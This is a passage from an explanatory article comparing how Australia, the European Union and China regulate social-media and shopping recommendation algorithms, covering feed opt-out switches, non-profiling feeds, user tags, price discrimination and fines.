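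The government described the plan as neither opt-in nor opt-out because the notification would offer both choices, according to Information Age's *'Digital duty of care' to let Aussies opt out* (2026). Most of the experts consulted for Pearlman (2026), *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, would have preferred recommendations to be off by default. That would help people who never open their settings, but if Mosseri is right about satisfaction, many of them would like their feed less. Asking everyone lets users decide, but the company would still design the question, and a bright button marked "Keep my personalised experience" could have much the same effect as having recommendations on by default.

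Another objection from experts, in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), was that an all-or-nothing choice misses more nuanced preferences. A person might want recommendations for music but not for politics. Meta's topic controls come closer to meeting that need, but they don't let users opt out of engagement ranking.

Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* includes the objection that people who leave the recommended feed can't stop the platform from profiling them. An academic there called for safer defaults and for limits on what ranking systems may pursue. Of these proposals, only the limits would change the ranking objective.

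Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, by 97 votes to 43 in the lower house and 36 to 23 in the Senate (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). Social media platforms will have to offer an easy-to-find switch that turns off algorithmic feeds (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). Companies that breach their duty face fines of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, and users will be able to sue them. The law takes effect in a year. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, calls it authoritarian and has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election.

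Much will depend on the detailed rules. The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), let the minister require "user empowerment tools", such as control over the kind of content a service recommends, but did not itself prescribe a feed switch. The law firm Mallesons, in *Digital duty of care*, summed this up as "My feed, my way - or the Minister's way". The draft also defined a recommender feature as one that selects material using any information linked to a user's account. Read literally, this would include a chronological feed of followed accounts, because the list of those accounts is linked to the user's account.

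Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that the United States government objected in September to possible mandates for "forced chronological feeds or opt-in recommendation systems". Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, answered that Australians would now decide for themselves what they see. An optional switch is easier to defend against this objection than a compulsory chronological feed would be.

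The law may also produce evidence about designers. Companies must write annual risk assessments, and the September draft required them to record why they expected a safety measure to work. It also required an assessment before any change that could create new risks. If Facebook had been under this rule in 2018, it might have had to write down the risks of rewarding comments before it launched that change. But the draft made these assessments available only to the regulator, on request, and not to the public.

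### The European Union's rules

The Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, since August 2023. Platforms must describe the main criteria behind their recommendations and explain why some criteria count more than others. The largest must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. This version need not be chronological. A video app could show whatever is popular nearby, and a shop could show its bestsellers.

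The rule addresses a concern of the delivery customers who didn't want a recommender to guess their income. It does less for people who were bored, because a bestseller list changes slowly and is the same for everyone. The explanations don't have to include the actual weights, so a user may learn that comments matter without learning that a comment counts as much as thirty likes.

A Dutch case showed how a company can offer an option and still make it hard to use. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to reach for users in the Netherlands and to remember their choice. It set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

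The European Commission has also pursued shopping platforms. In October 2024, it opened proceedings against Temu, partly over whether the company disclosed how it recommends products and gave users an easy way to choose recommendations not based on profiling. In June 2025, it made AliExpress's commitments binding, including some on the transparency of its recommender system. But the Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ranking.

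The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce wider risks, such as those to elections and fundamental rights. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) found little to suggest that Australia's draft would extend that far in practice. The European requirement can apply to the ranking objective. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act, citing its highly personalised recommender, endless scrolling and autoplay. If the finding is confirmed, TikTok may have to change what everyone sees, including people who never change their settings.

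### China's rules

China's provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, about ten months after the interviews in which Chen and colleagues dropped controllability from their list of values. The provisions apply to shops and delivery apps as well as social media. Companies must tell people that they use such algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles. They must also offer either recommendations that ignore personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off, and let users choose or delete the tags that describe them.

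The tags allow finer control than a single switch, since a customer could delete "high income" but keep "likes noodles". This works only if the company shows the tags it actually uses. A modern recommender may never create a tag for income, and deleting a tag would not change the past orders it learns from.

The provisions address two other complaints from the interviews. They encourage companies to make recommendations less repetitive but don't require it, so customers bored by the repetition have nothing to enforce. They also forbid companies from using people's preferences or buying habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, which many customers suspected companies of doing.

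| | European Union | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Applies to the largest platforms since August 2023 | In effect since March 2022 | Passed in November 2026, takes effect in a year |
| Choice of feed | A version without profiling | A version that ignores personal characteristics, or an off switch | An off switch on social media |
| Control over tags | Not required | Required | Not in the September draft |
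| Unfair price differences | Not covered by the Act | Forbidden | Not covered |
| Maximum fine | 6% of global revenue | 100,000 yuan for breaking the rules on feed choice | A$109 million or 5% of global revenue |

A fine of 100,000 yuan is trivial for a large platform, so Chinese regulators have relied on other laws and on enforcement campaigns. In November 2024, they began a campaign against repetitive recommendations, price discrimination and algorithms that push couriers to hurry. They announced another ban on profile-based pricing in January 2026, which suggests that the 2022 rule had not ended the practice, or at least the suspicion of it. The customers who went to court also found that a right to equal prices is hard to enforce.

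A ban on unequal prices also doesn't cover the practice Guo Ru described, of showing richer customers more expensive restaurants. Turning off personalisation would stop this, but it would also stop the app from remembering that a customer is vegetarian.
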